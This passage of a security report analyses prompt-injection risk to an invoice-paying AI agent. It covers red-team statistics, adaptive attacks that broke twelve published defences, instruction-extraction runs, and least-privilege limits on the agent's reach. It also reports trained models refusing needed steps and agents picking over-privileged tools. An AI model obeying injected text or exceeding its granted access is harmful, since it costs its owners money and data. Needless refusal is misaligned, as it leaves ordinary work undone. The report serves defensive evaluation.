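The forecasts depend on only ten values, so an unlucky sample can make them inaccurate, and a small test may not include any of the extreme cases. Measuring such small probabilities also takes a lot of computation. Jones and colleagues mostly calculated them from the probabilities that the model assigned to one specific output. A wrongful payment by the accounts assistant comes at the end of several tool calls and could happen in many ways, so the team would have to run each email many times and count the wrongful payments. In a smaller experiment, the researchers used this kind of repeated sampling, with 100 responses per prompt, and 500 for some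 substances. That is enough to notice an email that works once in 100 runs, but probably not one that works once in 10,000.

### Attackers choose their methods

All these calculations apply only to attacks chosen in the same way as the tests. A thief picks a method because it might work, and has no reason to pick the ones the testers picked. The firm never tried the comments field, so it cannot tell from its results how often an attack through that field would work.

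If no kind of attack is more than ten times as common among real attackers as among the testers, and each kind works equally well for both, then real attackers succeed at most ten times as often as the testers. An upper bound of 1% on the testers' success rate then becomes 10% for real attackers. If real attackers use a method that the testers never used, no such multiple exists, and the tests give no upper bound on how often real attackers succeed.

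Anthropic's browser tests of Opus 4.6 show how large the difference can be. In February 2026, an automated attacker with ten attempts per scenario broke eight of 389 scenarios (2.06%). Standard statistics give a 95% upper bound of about 4% on the share of similar scenarios it could break. Anthropic then had professional red-teamers look for attacks in more complex environments. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, reports that they succeeded in 45.81% of attempts and broke 80.41% of 148 environments, again without extra safeguards. Both the attackers and the environments had changed, so it is unclear from these figures which mattered more, but both can also change when a real thief attacks.

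Software testers debated this question long before language models. Böhme cites Hamlet and Taylor's view that however long a fuzzer runs without finding a vulnerability, nobody can report with any degree of confidence that there is none. His own guarantee covers only the chance that the same fuzzer will find one if it keeps running. His experiments support this guarantee, since the fuzzer's early results predicted its later ones, but he did not test whether they also predict what a different tool or a determined person would find.

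Jones and colleagues likewise assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, and they acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt. They suggest that developers could draw test prompts from past use or run small trials with real users. They also discuss the main alternative, searching as hard as possible for the worst attack. This can find attacks too rare to matter in practice, or miss serious ones by searching in the wrong place.

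How much this matters depends on who is attacking. In surveys of the web, most injections reused a few templates, so a collection of old emails may resemble what careless criminals send. The accounts assistant's bound of 1.5% is a fairly good guide to the risk from those criminals, but a poor guide to the risk from a former supplier who knows the company's procedures and writes one email with care.

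### Deciding when to stop

The estimates are more reliable when they are used to predict what further testing will find. Suppose the 200 successes came from 20,000 automated attempts at $2 each. One attempt in 100 succeeds, and one success in ten is of a new kind, so the team can expect to find a new kind about once every 1,000 attempts, or $2,000. That is worth paying when each kind could lead to a $4,800 theft. If the team continues to 400 successes and only two kinds have appeared just once, the next new kind will take about 20,000 attempts and cost $40,000. The team should then stop testing invoices this way and spend the money on testing the comments field, or on different testers.

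Böhme saw the same need at a larger scale. Google's service for testing open-source software was generating about 10 trillion inputs a day and gave each project roughly the same amount of time, although for some projects it stopped finding anything new after a few hours. The accounts team has 30 combinations of entry and exit to cover, and it can move effort from those where it has stopped making discoveries to those where one-offs are still common.

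Forecasts can also help a team choose which model to generate attacks with. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many prompts from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. They chose correctly 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that was more often right. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, they chose correctly 79% of the time.

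The rule of three is also a quick way to check other people's claims. If a vendor's product survived 40 attacks, that shows only that attacks like those 40 probably succeed less than about 7% of the time.

Successful attacks are stronger evidence than failed ones because interpreting them requires no assumption about sampling. The accounts assistant made 15 wrongful payments in 1,000 attempts, and an attacker with the firm's skill and knowledge could probably do at least as well. The owner should treat 1.5% as a starting point, not a maximum, when estimating what a capable thief could achieve.

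## Testing defences against attacks they were not built for

The accounts assistant paid 1.5% of the malicious invoices in the firm's test, and its owner will want to lower that figure. Many vendors offer defences, most of which add warnings to the prompt, train the model on past attacks, screen incoming text with a detector model, or run a hidden check. Their developers often report that almost no attacks get through. Those results may be accurate for the attacks the developers tested, but a thief may use different ones.

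### Four kinds of defence

Warnings in the prompt are the easiest of these defences to add. In spotlighting, the harness puts markers around everything a tool returns, and the prompt tells the model not to follow instructions between the markers. In prompt sandwiching, the harness repeats the owner's task after each tool result, so the accounts assistant would read a supplier's email and then a reminder to process the new invoices. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) traces both methods to the idea that attacks work by distracting the model from its task. An attacker can get around them by presenting the harmful action as a step the task requires.

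Developers can also train the model to resist planted instructions. MetaSecAlign, for example, was trained on documents that contained them. Each document was paired with two responses, one that does the owner's task and one that obeys the planted instruction, and training made the first more likely. This approach assumes that a model trained on some attacks will also resist others.

A detector is a separate, usually much smaller model that labels each piece of incoming text as safe or suspicious. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, for example, has 86 million parameters. Meta trained it on known attacks and ordinary text, so it works best when a new attack resembles those in its training data.

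Hidden checks rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text has presumably taken control of it. MELON runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the owner's task replaced by a request to summarise the tool results. If the accounts assistant requests the same $4,800 payment in both runs, the request probably came from the invoice. MELON assumes that a planted instruction will have the same effect in both runs.

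He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, argue that all four approaches judge whether incoming text looks or behaves like an attack, when they should judge whether the agent's next action follows from its owner's task. An attacker can change how the text looks without changing its aim. For example, a detector trained on commands may miss a sentence that doesn't command an action but mentions it in passing as something colleagues have already agreed on.

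### How an adaptive attack works

Nearly all adaptive attacks repeat the same four steps, which Nasr and colleagues call propose, score, select and update. The attacker writes several candidate texts, scores each by how far it moved the agent towards the target, keeps the best, and uses the results to write the next batch.

An attacker targeting the accounts assistant might start with ten altered invoices and a copy of the assistant protected by a detector. The detector blocks seven, and the assistant ignores two more. The last one gets the assistant to look up a supplier's bank details, but the assistant then stops and asks a clerk. All ten have failed, and a static test would end there. An adaptive attacker gives the last invoice the highest score and writes ten variations on it. If one of them gets the assistant to prepare a payment, the attacker bases the next batch on that one.

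Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways. The first used the model's internal calculations to find useful changes to the text, but was unreliable. The second trained a language model to write attacks, rewarding it when they worked. In the third, a language model repeatedly rewrote the most promising attempts. For the fourth, they held an online contest with more than 500 participants.

The researchers assumed that the attacker knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power. Cryptographers have made a similar assumption since the 1880s, because a design that depends on secrecy fails once somebody reveals how it works. The researchers did not try to measure how much each attack would cost, which would matter to a thief who stands to gain $4,800.

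### Twelve broken defences

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. For each defence, they picked the attack they thought most likely to work. These adaptive attacks defeated all 12, though they were less successful against PIGuard than against the others.

| Defence | Approach | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
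|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Warning | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Warning | Over 95% |
| RPO | Warning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detector | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden check | Bypassed in every trial |
| MELON | Hidden check | 95% |

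(RPO and Circuit Breakers are meant to stop jailbreaks. The rest are meant mainly for prompt injection.)

Fixed attacks had succeeded much less often. On AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office tasks with planted attacks, they succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two prompt-injection warnings and 2% against MetaSecAlign.

The successful attacks mostly exploited the assumption behind each defence. Attacks that beat the trained models often imitated messages from the system. The detectors missed attacks that looked like routine office policy, and a detector strict enough to catch them would also have blocked many genuine messages. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker redefined the terms of the original task instead of contradicting it.

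The search beat MELON 76% of the time even when the attacker knew nothing about the defence, because some texts happened to work only in the normal run. Once the attacker knew the design, it soon found text that had no harmful effect whenever the agent was summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%.

Nasr and colleagues compare the failure of the trained models with earlier work on image recognition, where training on a fixed collection of attacks never gave lasting protection. Training helped only when developers generated new attacks against the model as it learned, and even then it protected only against those types of attack.

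On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the human participants between them succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. There were hundreds of participants and only one program, so a typical person would not necessarily beat it. Automated attackers have also improved since, as OpenAI's GPT-Red showed.

The 12 rates come from different tests and models, so they can't be used to rank the defences. They also don't show that 95% of attacks would work on a good agent today. They are strong evidence that a result near zero against fixed attacks is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do.

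### What later tests added

He and colleagues repeated the comparison in June 2026 with seven defences and a small open model, Qwen3-4B. For each defence, they took the most successful fixed attack and the most successful adaptive one. The average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On a second small model, the adaptive attacks' average was 11.5 percentage points higher. Some of the difference may be due to the choice of cases, since the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that the researchers had selected as vulnerable.

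A defence can also fail against a fixed attack that its developers didn't anticipate. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested defences against pop-ups on otherwise normal web pages. Each pop-up showed an ordinary notice, such as a request to sign in again, with a button that led to a page or file the attacker controlled. Several of the defences had stopped nearly all of an older set of pop-ups that openly stated what the attacker wanted. The new pop-ups still succeeded at least 87% of the time against 9 of the 11 defences for browser agents, compared with 89.3% with no defence.

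Adaptive attacks, with up to ten tries per page, raised the average attack success rate to about 92%. Most of the defences had already failed, so that average is a poor measure of how much adapting helped. Adapting had the clearest effect on a detector called SnapGuard, raising the attackers' success rate from 15.9% to 80.6%. SnapGuard had done well against the fixed pop-ups partly by luck, because it measures how visually complex a page is, and plain borders in the test's screenshots had set off most of its alarms.

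Short tests can also mislead. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, an automated attacker tried to extract three secrets from a chatbot's instructions, sending ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds. The chatbot with a sandwich defence had released only a fragment of its instructions after 25 rounds, but it revealed nearly all of them in round 277. Security rules in the prompt lasted 49 rounds, and a filter that screened incoming messages lasted 39. In each case the attacker made almost no progress for many rounds and then broke through in a single round, so the early results would have given a buyer no warning.

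### The filter that held

In the same experiments, only the set-ups with an output filter had no reported leaks, in what was given as 15,000 attacks. (The researchers describe six runs of 5,000 attacks each, which would make 30,000.) The filter was ordinary code that blocked any response repeating part of the chatbot's secret instructions. It used a list of three secrets to protect rather than a list of attacks, so the list stayed the same when the attacker found new tricks.

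However, the researchers counted leaks by searching for exact matches, just as the filter did, so a secret spelled out letter by letter would have escaped both the filter and the count. The result of zero leaks therefore covers only word-for-word leaks. The attacks also came through the chat window instead of documents. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing.

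A similar filter for the accounts assistant could check outgoing emails for any bank account number in the 60,000 records. It would have to ignore spaces and hyphens, and allow emails that confirm a supplier's own number to that supplier. It would still miss a message telling a competitor that a certain customer is three months behind on its bills, because that secret has no fixed wording to search for.

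The researchers also removed the output filter from a set-up that combined all the defences. The attacker then obtained only minor fragments, in 23 of 5,000 attempts. When each defence that relied on the model was used alone, the attacker had obtained nearly everything. Combining the defences evidently limited the damage, at least over 5,000 attempts, although Nasr and colleagues had found that adding more detectors did not stop their attacks.

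### When the attacker finds nothing

A failed adaptive attack might mean that the defence is strong or that the attacker was weak. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) faced this problem with their own defence. They trained a model to respond to a poisoned document as it would to the clean version. On AgentDojo, this reduced the success rate of fixed attacks on Google's Gemma 4 12B from 39.5% to 1.0%.

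Dhouib and colleagues then tried PISmith, a program that learns to write better injections from the scores of its earlier ones. For most combinations of model and defence, every score was zero, so the program could not learn which injections were more promising. They wrote that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness", left the runs out of their results, and claimed only that their defence works against fixed attacks.

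A tester can check whether an attacker is able to find weaknesses by running it against a system known to be weak. Results from He and colleagues, who developed a defence called RETA, allow this check. In RETA, the model reasons at each step about whether its actions follow from its owner's task. Six adaptive attacks succeeded against RETA 2.92% of the time on one model and 3.75% on another. The same attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that had done well on fixed attacks, so they could clearly find weaknesses.

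Automated attackers tend to repeat one trick that works, so RETA's developers trained the defence against an attacker rewarded for finding methods unlike its earlier ones. However, they tested the defence themselves, using only automated attackers, and outsiders may be better at breaking it. RETA's approach would also help the accounts assistant more against an attempt to change a supplier's bank details, which doesn't follow from a request to process invoices, than against a convincing fake invoice, since paying invoices is part of that request.

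### Defences that block legitimate work

A defence's attack success rate should be reported with how much work the agent still gets done, because an agent that does nothing is completely secure. In the tests by Dhouib and colleagues, Prompt Guard 2 reduced the attack success rate on Gemma from 39.5% to 16.1%. But whenever it flagged a tool result, the harness replaced the entire result with a notice, and the share of tasks that the agent completed while under attack fell from 64.0% to 42.9%.

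Training can have a similar effect. In one task, a user asked an agent to change a password, which required a verification code that the agent could look up with its tools. The original model found the code and changed the password. After defensive training, the model stopped and asked the user for the code, even though its instructions were to finish without help. The training had taught it to distrust directions in tool results, including those it needed to complete the task.

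More training against attacks can make a model worse at other tasks. On Nvidia's Nemotron model, doubling the training steps in one defence cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 4.0% to 0.7%, but the model's score on a basic programming test fell from 64.6 to 13.4.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they retrained a detector on their own pop-ups. The success rate of the fixed attacks on browser agents fell from 87.0% to zero, while false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 76.7%. If a detector wrongly flagged the same share of the accounts assistant's 400 daily emails and invoices, clerks would have to check about 300 genuine ones a day.

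### Do newer models resist new attacks?

Many of these experiments used small or older models, and the leading models have improved quickly. The best reason to be optimistic is a set of results from Anthropic and others, in which newer Claude models did much better than earlier ones on similar tests in 2026:

| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Graphical interface, success per attempt | Opus 4.6 (February): 17.8% | Opus 5 (July): 0.54% |
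| Graphical interface, scenarios broken within 200 attempts | Opus 4.6: 78.6% | Opus 5: 7.1% |
| Adaptive attacks on coding tasks | Opus 4.8: 2.09% | Fable 5 (June): 0.41% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, one attempt | Opus 4.8: 0.5% | Opus 5: 0.2% |

The coding comparison comes from Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that summarised Anthropic's June system card. The consultancy's figure for Opus 4.8 is the rate Anthropic measured with extra safeguards, so the 0.41% was probably measured with safeguards too. The graphical-interface results were measured without them.

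In the graphical interface, the attack success rate fell by a factor of about 33 in five months, against an attacker that could revise its attempts. If one attack a day reached the accounts assistant and succeeded at these rates, the company would lose a payment about every six days with the older model and about every six months with the newer one. Few of the add-on defences have done as well against adaptive attackers.

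Other developers' models have improved too. With no added defence, the same fixed attacks succeeded 5.8% of the time against the newer Qwen3.8 27B and 39.5% of the time against Gemma. Spotlighting lowered Qwen's rate to 0.9%, but Gemma's rose slightly, to 43.9%. Such a warning may help more if the model is already good at following it, so a company should test a defence on the model it uses.

Progress has been uneven, though. In its June system card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5, had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark but scored between two earlier models on coding and computer-use safety tests. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes from the same card that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection. Both accounts could be right, because a model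 can improve on one test and get worse on another. Anthropic also reported better resistance in its cheaper Sonnet 5 than in Sonnet 4.6, based partly on a new benchmark. In September, it described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external benchmark.

Changes to the tests make it harder to compare results over time. According to VentureBeat, none of 200 attempts to attack Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment succeeded in February. In Anthropic's later tests, Opus 4.8 without safeguards failed 7.03% of the time on coding tasks. The newer model may have been more vulnerable, but it seems more likely that the test was harder, since Anthropic had already replaced one automated attacker after its success rate fell to zero.

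It is less clear whether the improvement extends to new kinds of attack. An automated attacker that rewrites its text 200 times may produce a lot of new wording, but it usually keeps the same target and enters the system by the same route. The false facts that Choi and colleagues planted and the forged user messages in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests worked far more often than simpler attacks on the same systems. Both results predate the latest models, and finding out how much has changed would require repeating the attacks on those models.

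A fairer test would hold back an entire kind of attack from training. For example, developers could train a model on planted instructions and forged messages but not on false facts, then test it on false facts. If it resisted those almost as well as the attacks it was trained on, that would be good evidence that it had learned something general. Developers could also test the model on attacks that people discovered after its training ended.

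In the meantime, moving the accounts assistant to a newer model is probably a better investment than adding a detector to an old one. Models change quickly, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced another upgrade in November. The company should look for results on the exact model it plans to use and test the assistant again after switching.

### Judging a vendor's claim

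A vendor offers the accounts team a detector that "stops 99% of prompt injections". The team could check this claim as follows:

1. Ask when the attacks in the vendor's test became public. If the vendor had them while building the detector, the 99% may mostly show that it recognises its own training examples. The team should ask for results on a kind of attack that the vendor held back.
2. Test the assistant without the detector. If it already resists 97% of the same attacks, the detector has stopped only two more in every hundred.
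3. Give the attackers a description of the detector and a copy of the assistant with a fake payment system, and let them revise their attacks. Agree on a budget beforehand, such as two people for a week and an automated search with 200 tries per scenario.
4. Run the same search with the detector switched off. If the attackers can't break the unprotected assistant either, their failure against the detector is not evidence that it works.
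5. Include attacks that contain no instructions, such as false bank details in the comments field of a supplier record.
6. Use the fake payment system's log to decide which attacks succeeded, and have a person check them. Nasr and colleagues verified their successful attacks by hand, and they warn that models used to score attacks can themselves be fooled.
7. Run a month of genuine emails and invoices through the detector. With 400 items a day, a false-alarm rate of 1% means about four false alarms daily. If there is one real attack a day and the detector catches it, four out of five alarms will still be false.
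8. Repeat the test whenever the vendor updates the detector or the company changes the assistant's model.

Attackers might break 12 of 40 scenarios without the detector and 10 with it, a difference small enough to be chance. The detector could still be worth a small expense if it stops crude attacks, which are most of what researchers find on the open web. But it would not justify raising the assistant's $5,000 payment limit.

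## Working out and reducing what a compromised agent can reach

The accounts team has a rough idea of how often its assistant falls for the attacks tested so far, but can't reliably predict how the assistant will handle others. It knows which systems the assistant can use and how much the assistant can spend, so the team can limit the damage from a successful attack without knowing how that attack will work.

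### The argument for limiting reach

An agent's reach is everything it can read, change, spend or send with the access it has. The argument for reducing it has three steps:

1. Nobody knows how likely a compromise is. It depends partly on attackers, who decide how often to try and which methods to use.
2. A compromised agent can do no more than its access allows, however the attacker managed to sway it.
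3. Limiting that access therefore limits the loss from every attack, including attacks nobody has thought of.

OpenAI says that agents that use a web browser can encounter hostile instructions across an "effectively unbounded surface area" of emails, shared documents, forums and web pages. It says the harm could extend to anything the user can do in a browser, including sending money. A company can't check every page before the agent reads it, but it can decide whether the agent is able to send money.

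The expected loss in a year is at most the expected number of compromises multiplied by the worst loss from one of them, so halving either number halves this maximum. The company can measure how much a better detector helps only on the attacks it tests. But if it lowers the payment limit from $5,000 to $2,500, the payment system will enforce the new limit whatever the attack.

Step 2 is true almost by definition, so the argument depends on how well the company knows what the agent can reach. Microsoft's Copilot had no tool for sending data to strangers, but in the EchoLeak attack the data got out through the interface that displayed its answers. Software outside the model must also enforce the limits. Telling the accounts assistant never to pay more than $1,000 doesn't reduce what it can reach, because a compromised assistant may ignore the instruction.

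A compromised agent can also do harm through other people's work. If a thief gets the assistant to change the bank details in a supplier's record, a clerk who later pays a genuine $60,000 bill by hand may send the money to the thief. The $5,000 limit would not prevent this, because it covers only the assistant's own payments.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Saltzer and Schroeder made this argument about ordinary programs in 1975. Their paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the privileges that the job requires. *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2005) reproduces their reasons, which do not depend on knowing in advance what will go wrong. Mainly, the principle limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the number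 of ways privileged programs can interact, which makes improper uses of a privilege less likely.

In an example from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies, an organisation breaks the principle by letting an agent write to any file on its computers so that the agent can install security patches. A malicious insider asks the agent to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because it has permission to, even though the insider does not.

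The agent in this example is a confused deputy, a term from Hardy's essay *The Confused Deputy* (1988). The essay tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to the directory that held them, which also held the billing records. A customer named the billing file as the one to receive the debugging output, and the compiler wrote over the company's bills.

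Hardy finds problems with all the obvious repairs. The compiler could not refuse to write to that directory, because some people might have good reason to send output there. It could check for the billing file by name, but somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Tymshare's rules for opening files grew to contain fourteen "ands" and "ors". Each new permission made some secure program insecure, and each new restriction stopped a legitimate program from working.

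Hardy thought the underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, Tymshare and the customer, and no way to state which one it was using. His solution was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket proving that its holder may use a particular object. The customer would give the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of typing a file name. A customer with no right to change the billing file would have no ticket for it.

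The accounts assistant's payment tool has the same flaw as the compiler. It uses the company's authority to pay whatever account number it is given, including one a thief has put on a fake invoice. The company could replace it with a tool that accepts only a ticket for an approved purchase order, with the payee and the maximum amount already fixed. The assistant would then have no way to enter an account number from an invoice.

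Capabilities don't solve the whole problem for an agent, though. Hardy's compiler already distinguished statistics from debugging output, and only lacked a way to express the difference. A language model may confuse its owner's wishes with a stranger's, which is why the NCSC article on prompt injection calls it inherently confusable. If the assistant held tickets for every open purchase order, an attacker might persuade it to use the wrong one, so the harness should give it only the ticket for the invoice it is handling. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) applies similar reasoning to tools, treating every tool visible to the model as authority the agent already holds. It argues that an agent should receive a high-risk tool only when the task needs it and somebody has authorised its use.

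### Three measures of reach

OpenAI suggests three measures for comparing agents and deciding where they need stronger controls. For the accounts assistant, they come out as follows:

| Measure | Meaning | Accounts assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable surface | Which data and systems are open to the agent, what it can do with them, and where it can send things | 12 tools, 60,000 records, the mailbox, and any email address, web page or bank account |
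| Effective blast radius | The harm still possible with enforced limits in place | Up to 40 wrong payments a day of up to $5,000 each, and any record leaked or altered |
| Maximum completed effect | The worst outcome before another independent decision is required | 40 × $5,000 = $200,000 paid out in a day, and all 60,000 records disclosed |

The last measure depends on how often somebody checks. The maximum is $200,000 if a clerk compares the payments with the bank statement every morning and can stop the assistant when something is wrong. If the clerk does this only on Mondays, the maximum is $1.4 million. If the clerk only reads the assistant's own summary, there is no independent decision, because a compromised assistant can write a false summary.

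Daily limits do not slow the disclosure of records, and nobody can undo a disclosure. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies for a person to approve. The approval limits what the agent can send in a reply, but the agent has still read the cases and could disclose them through another permitted route. So a company has to limit both what the agent reads and where it can send information.

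OpenAI also recommends asking which outcomes would be irreversible, costly or hard to detect. The answers may change which risks the accounts team addresses first. Altered bank details are easy to correct, but they could go unnoticed for weeks while staff pay genuine bills to a thief, so they deserve as much attention as the payments.

### What to cut, and what it costs

#### Fewer tools

The assistant needed only five of its 12 tools to process the routine packaging invoice, the ones that read the mailbox, open attachments, look up supplier records, look up purchase orders and make payments. If the company removed the other seven, the assistant would lose three of its four most dangerous tools, which send emails, edit records and look up web pages. Web pages would also stop being a source of untrusted text. That would leave four sources and five tools, so the number of three-step paths would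 fall from 8,640 to 4 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 500. But clerks would have to write to suppliers about missing order numbers, update the records and research new suppliers themselves.

If the company leaves all the tools in place, it relies on the assistant to use the dangerous ones only when necessary. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models on this by offering them powerful tools alongside weaker ones that were enough for the job. Most of the models sometimes chose a tool with more privileges than they needed, though Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so less than 10% of the time. The models did so more often after a tool failed, when many quickly switched to a more powerful tool instead of trying another weak one. A thief might be able to cause such failures, for example by sending a file that the ordinary attachment reader can't open.

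Removing narrow tools achieves little if the agent keeps a broad one that can do the same things. In November 2025, Willison described an attack that the security firm PromptArmor had demonstrated on Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Antigravity's file-reading tools blocked access to a file containing access keys, but the model then opened it with a different tool that could run any command on the computer. An accounts assistant with 12 tools probably has many more in practice if it can run code.

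#### Credentials for one task

A credential is a key or password that a system accepts as proof of permission. Companies often give an agent permanent credentials because they are simple to set up. OpenAI recommends temporary ones instead. When somebody requests a task, the system creates a token that records who asked and what the task permits. The harness then exchanges the token for narrower credentials, each of which allows one action on one system. The credentials stay outside the prompt, so the model cannot reveal them.

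For the accounts assistant, the company could issue a credential that opens one supplier's record and one purchase order, and expires when the assistant finishes the invoice. A thief would then get at most one record per email instead of 60,000. Ordinary software would have to choose the record, since an attacker could influence the model's choice. This restriction takes engineering work and makes the assistant less capable. If it sees only one record at a time, it cannot detect that two suppliers have the same bank account, which is a useful sign of fraud.

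In the attack on Cline, the intruder may have taken the publishing credential during the suspicious nightly jobs of early February. If so, the credential still worked about two weeks later. If it had expired at the end of each job, the intruder would have had to use it straight away.

A company can lose this benefit if its systems check a permission once and then reuse the result. The five countries' agencies describe a customer-support agent whose permissions the system checks only at start-up. An attacker who takes over a connected scheduling program can use the old approvals to reach account functions, then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend checking every request. OpenAI adds that stopping a task may not cancel a credential that another service already holds, and cancelling a credential doesn't stop work already under way, so the company needs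 to be able to do both.

#### Network destinations

An attacker who wants to steal records needs a way to send them out. In June 2026, OpenAI released Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that restricts outgoing network requests. Injected instructions can still reach the model and distort its answers, but the model has fewer ways to send data out. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, said that the setting reduces what ChatGPT can do and is meant for people at higher risk. Willison welcomed the restriction because it does not rely on another AI model, which an attacker could also fool. He also inferred that ChatGPT's default settings do not give robust protection against a determined data thief.

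If the accounts assistant keeps its email tool, the mail server could let it send only to the address already on file for the supplier whose invoice it is handling. A supplier writing from a new address would then have to wait for a clerk. Data can also leak through approved destinations, so the team would have to test them.

#### Spending caps

The $5,000 limit applies to each payment, so a thief can take more by requesting several. A cap on the daily total would limit the loss better. If the assistant's genuine payments rarely exceed $50,000 a day, a cap at that level would cut the maximum loss from $200,000 to $50,000, though on a few busy days some suppliers would be paid a day late. OpenAI advises placing such controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, which here means in the payment system. If the cap were in the harness, anyone who obtained the payment credential could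 bypass it.

The same approach works for anything else an agent can spend. Willison recommends that any cloud-computing keys visible to a coding agent belong to a test account with a strict spending limit, so that someone who steals them can't run up a large bill.

#### Payees fixed by a person

If the assistant could pay only the 900 accounts that a clerk has confirmed by phone, it could not pay an unknown thief. With ten new suppliers a month and 15 minutes per call, the calls would take a clerk two and a half hours a month. A dishonest supplier could still get paid for an inflated invoice, but the company would know who had the money and might recover it, which is seldom possible when the money goes to a stranger's account.

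After all five cuts, a compromised assistant could pay out at most $50,000 a day, and only to known suppliers, and could read one record for each invoice it received. The assistant would still pay the $1,840 packaging invoice without help.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

An organisation with dozens of agents may not have time to analyse each one this way, and some researchers have proposed simpler rules. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can use the untrusted content to make the agent fetch the data and send it out, but only if the agent has all three.

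Willison listed more than a dozen products in which researchers had found such attacks since 2023. The vendors had quickly fixed nearly all of them, usually by closing the route out. He has since called the route out the easiest of the three to remove, because an assistant without private data or outside content isn't much use. He distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, since an attacker can keep looking for one of the other 5%. He pointed out that vendors cannot protect users who combine tools from different sources, because no single vendor controls the combination.

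The accounts assistant has all three properties. But the trifecta describes data theft, and an attacker can steal money without private data. An assistant that could read invoices and make payments, but had no access to the 60,000 records, would pass Willison's test and could still lose $200,000 in a day.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of harm. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

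- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as a person approving its actions. In Meta's main example, a spam message contains instructions for an email assistant to forward its owner's private mail. The owner could let the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, which removes A, or run it in a test environment with no real data, which removes B. The owner could also let it send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, which restricts C.

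Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, praised the rule for including changes as well as communication, but soon objected that Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", including untrustworthy inputs combined with the ability to change things. He argued that this pair can do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any system that matters, whether or not it is private. An agent without B can change things only where the changes have no serious consequences, such as in an isolated test environment. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

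Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection in the case of the accounts assistant. The payment system is sensitive, and making a payment changes something, so a single payment tool provides both B and C. An assistant that reads invoices and pays them therefore has all three properties even without the customer records. But the reply makes the rule harder to use, because a team must first decide which systems are sensitive. A team that counted only private data under B would wrongly approve the assistant.

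Other pairs can lead to harm too. An agent that has sensitive access and can make changes but reads no outside text can still make mistakes, like the invoice agent in OpenAI's example that tried to renew a contract. If an agent reads outside text and private data but cannot act, an attacker can still use it to give false information to a clerk who can act. Meta acknowledges both problems and describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

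The rule also covers only one session at a time, which leaves a gap when an agent has memory. The accounts assistant could save a poisoned note in a session without payment access, then read it in a later session that has payment access but no outside emails. Each session seems to satisfy the rule, but the attacker's text has reached the payment tool. The team can close the gap only by treating the note as untrusted, because its content came from a stranger.

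The Rule of Two is a quick way to find the agents that need attention, but it gives the same result for an agent that can spend $50 and one that can spend $200,000. The maximum completed effect is a better guide to how much attention each agent needs.

### Working out whether a cut is worth it

Some cuts to an agent's reach are expensive. Suppose the company's payment system accepted only one payment at a time from the assistant and waited for a clerk to confirm it before accepting the next. The maximum completed effect would fall from $200,000 to $5,000, assuming that the clerk notices a wrong payment. With 40 payments a day, five minutes per confirmation, 250 working days and a labour cost of $36 an hour, the confirmations would cost about $30,000 a year.

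In the worst case, each compromise costs $195,000 more with broad access than without it. Broad access is therefore worth keeping only if the expected number of compromises a year is below

$30,000 / ($200,000 − $5,000) = 0.154

or about one every six and a half years. The number of hostile emails needed to reach this threshold depends on how often they succeed:

| Success rate per hostile email | Hostile emails a year that exceed the threshold |
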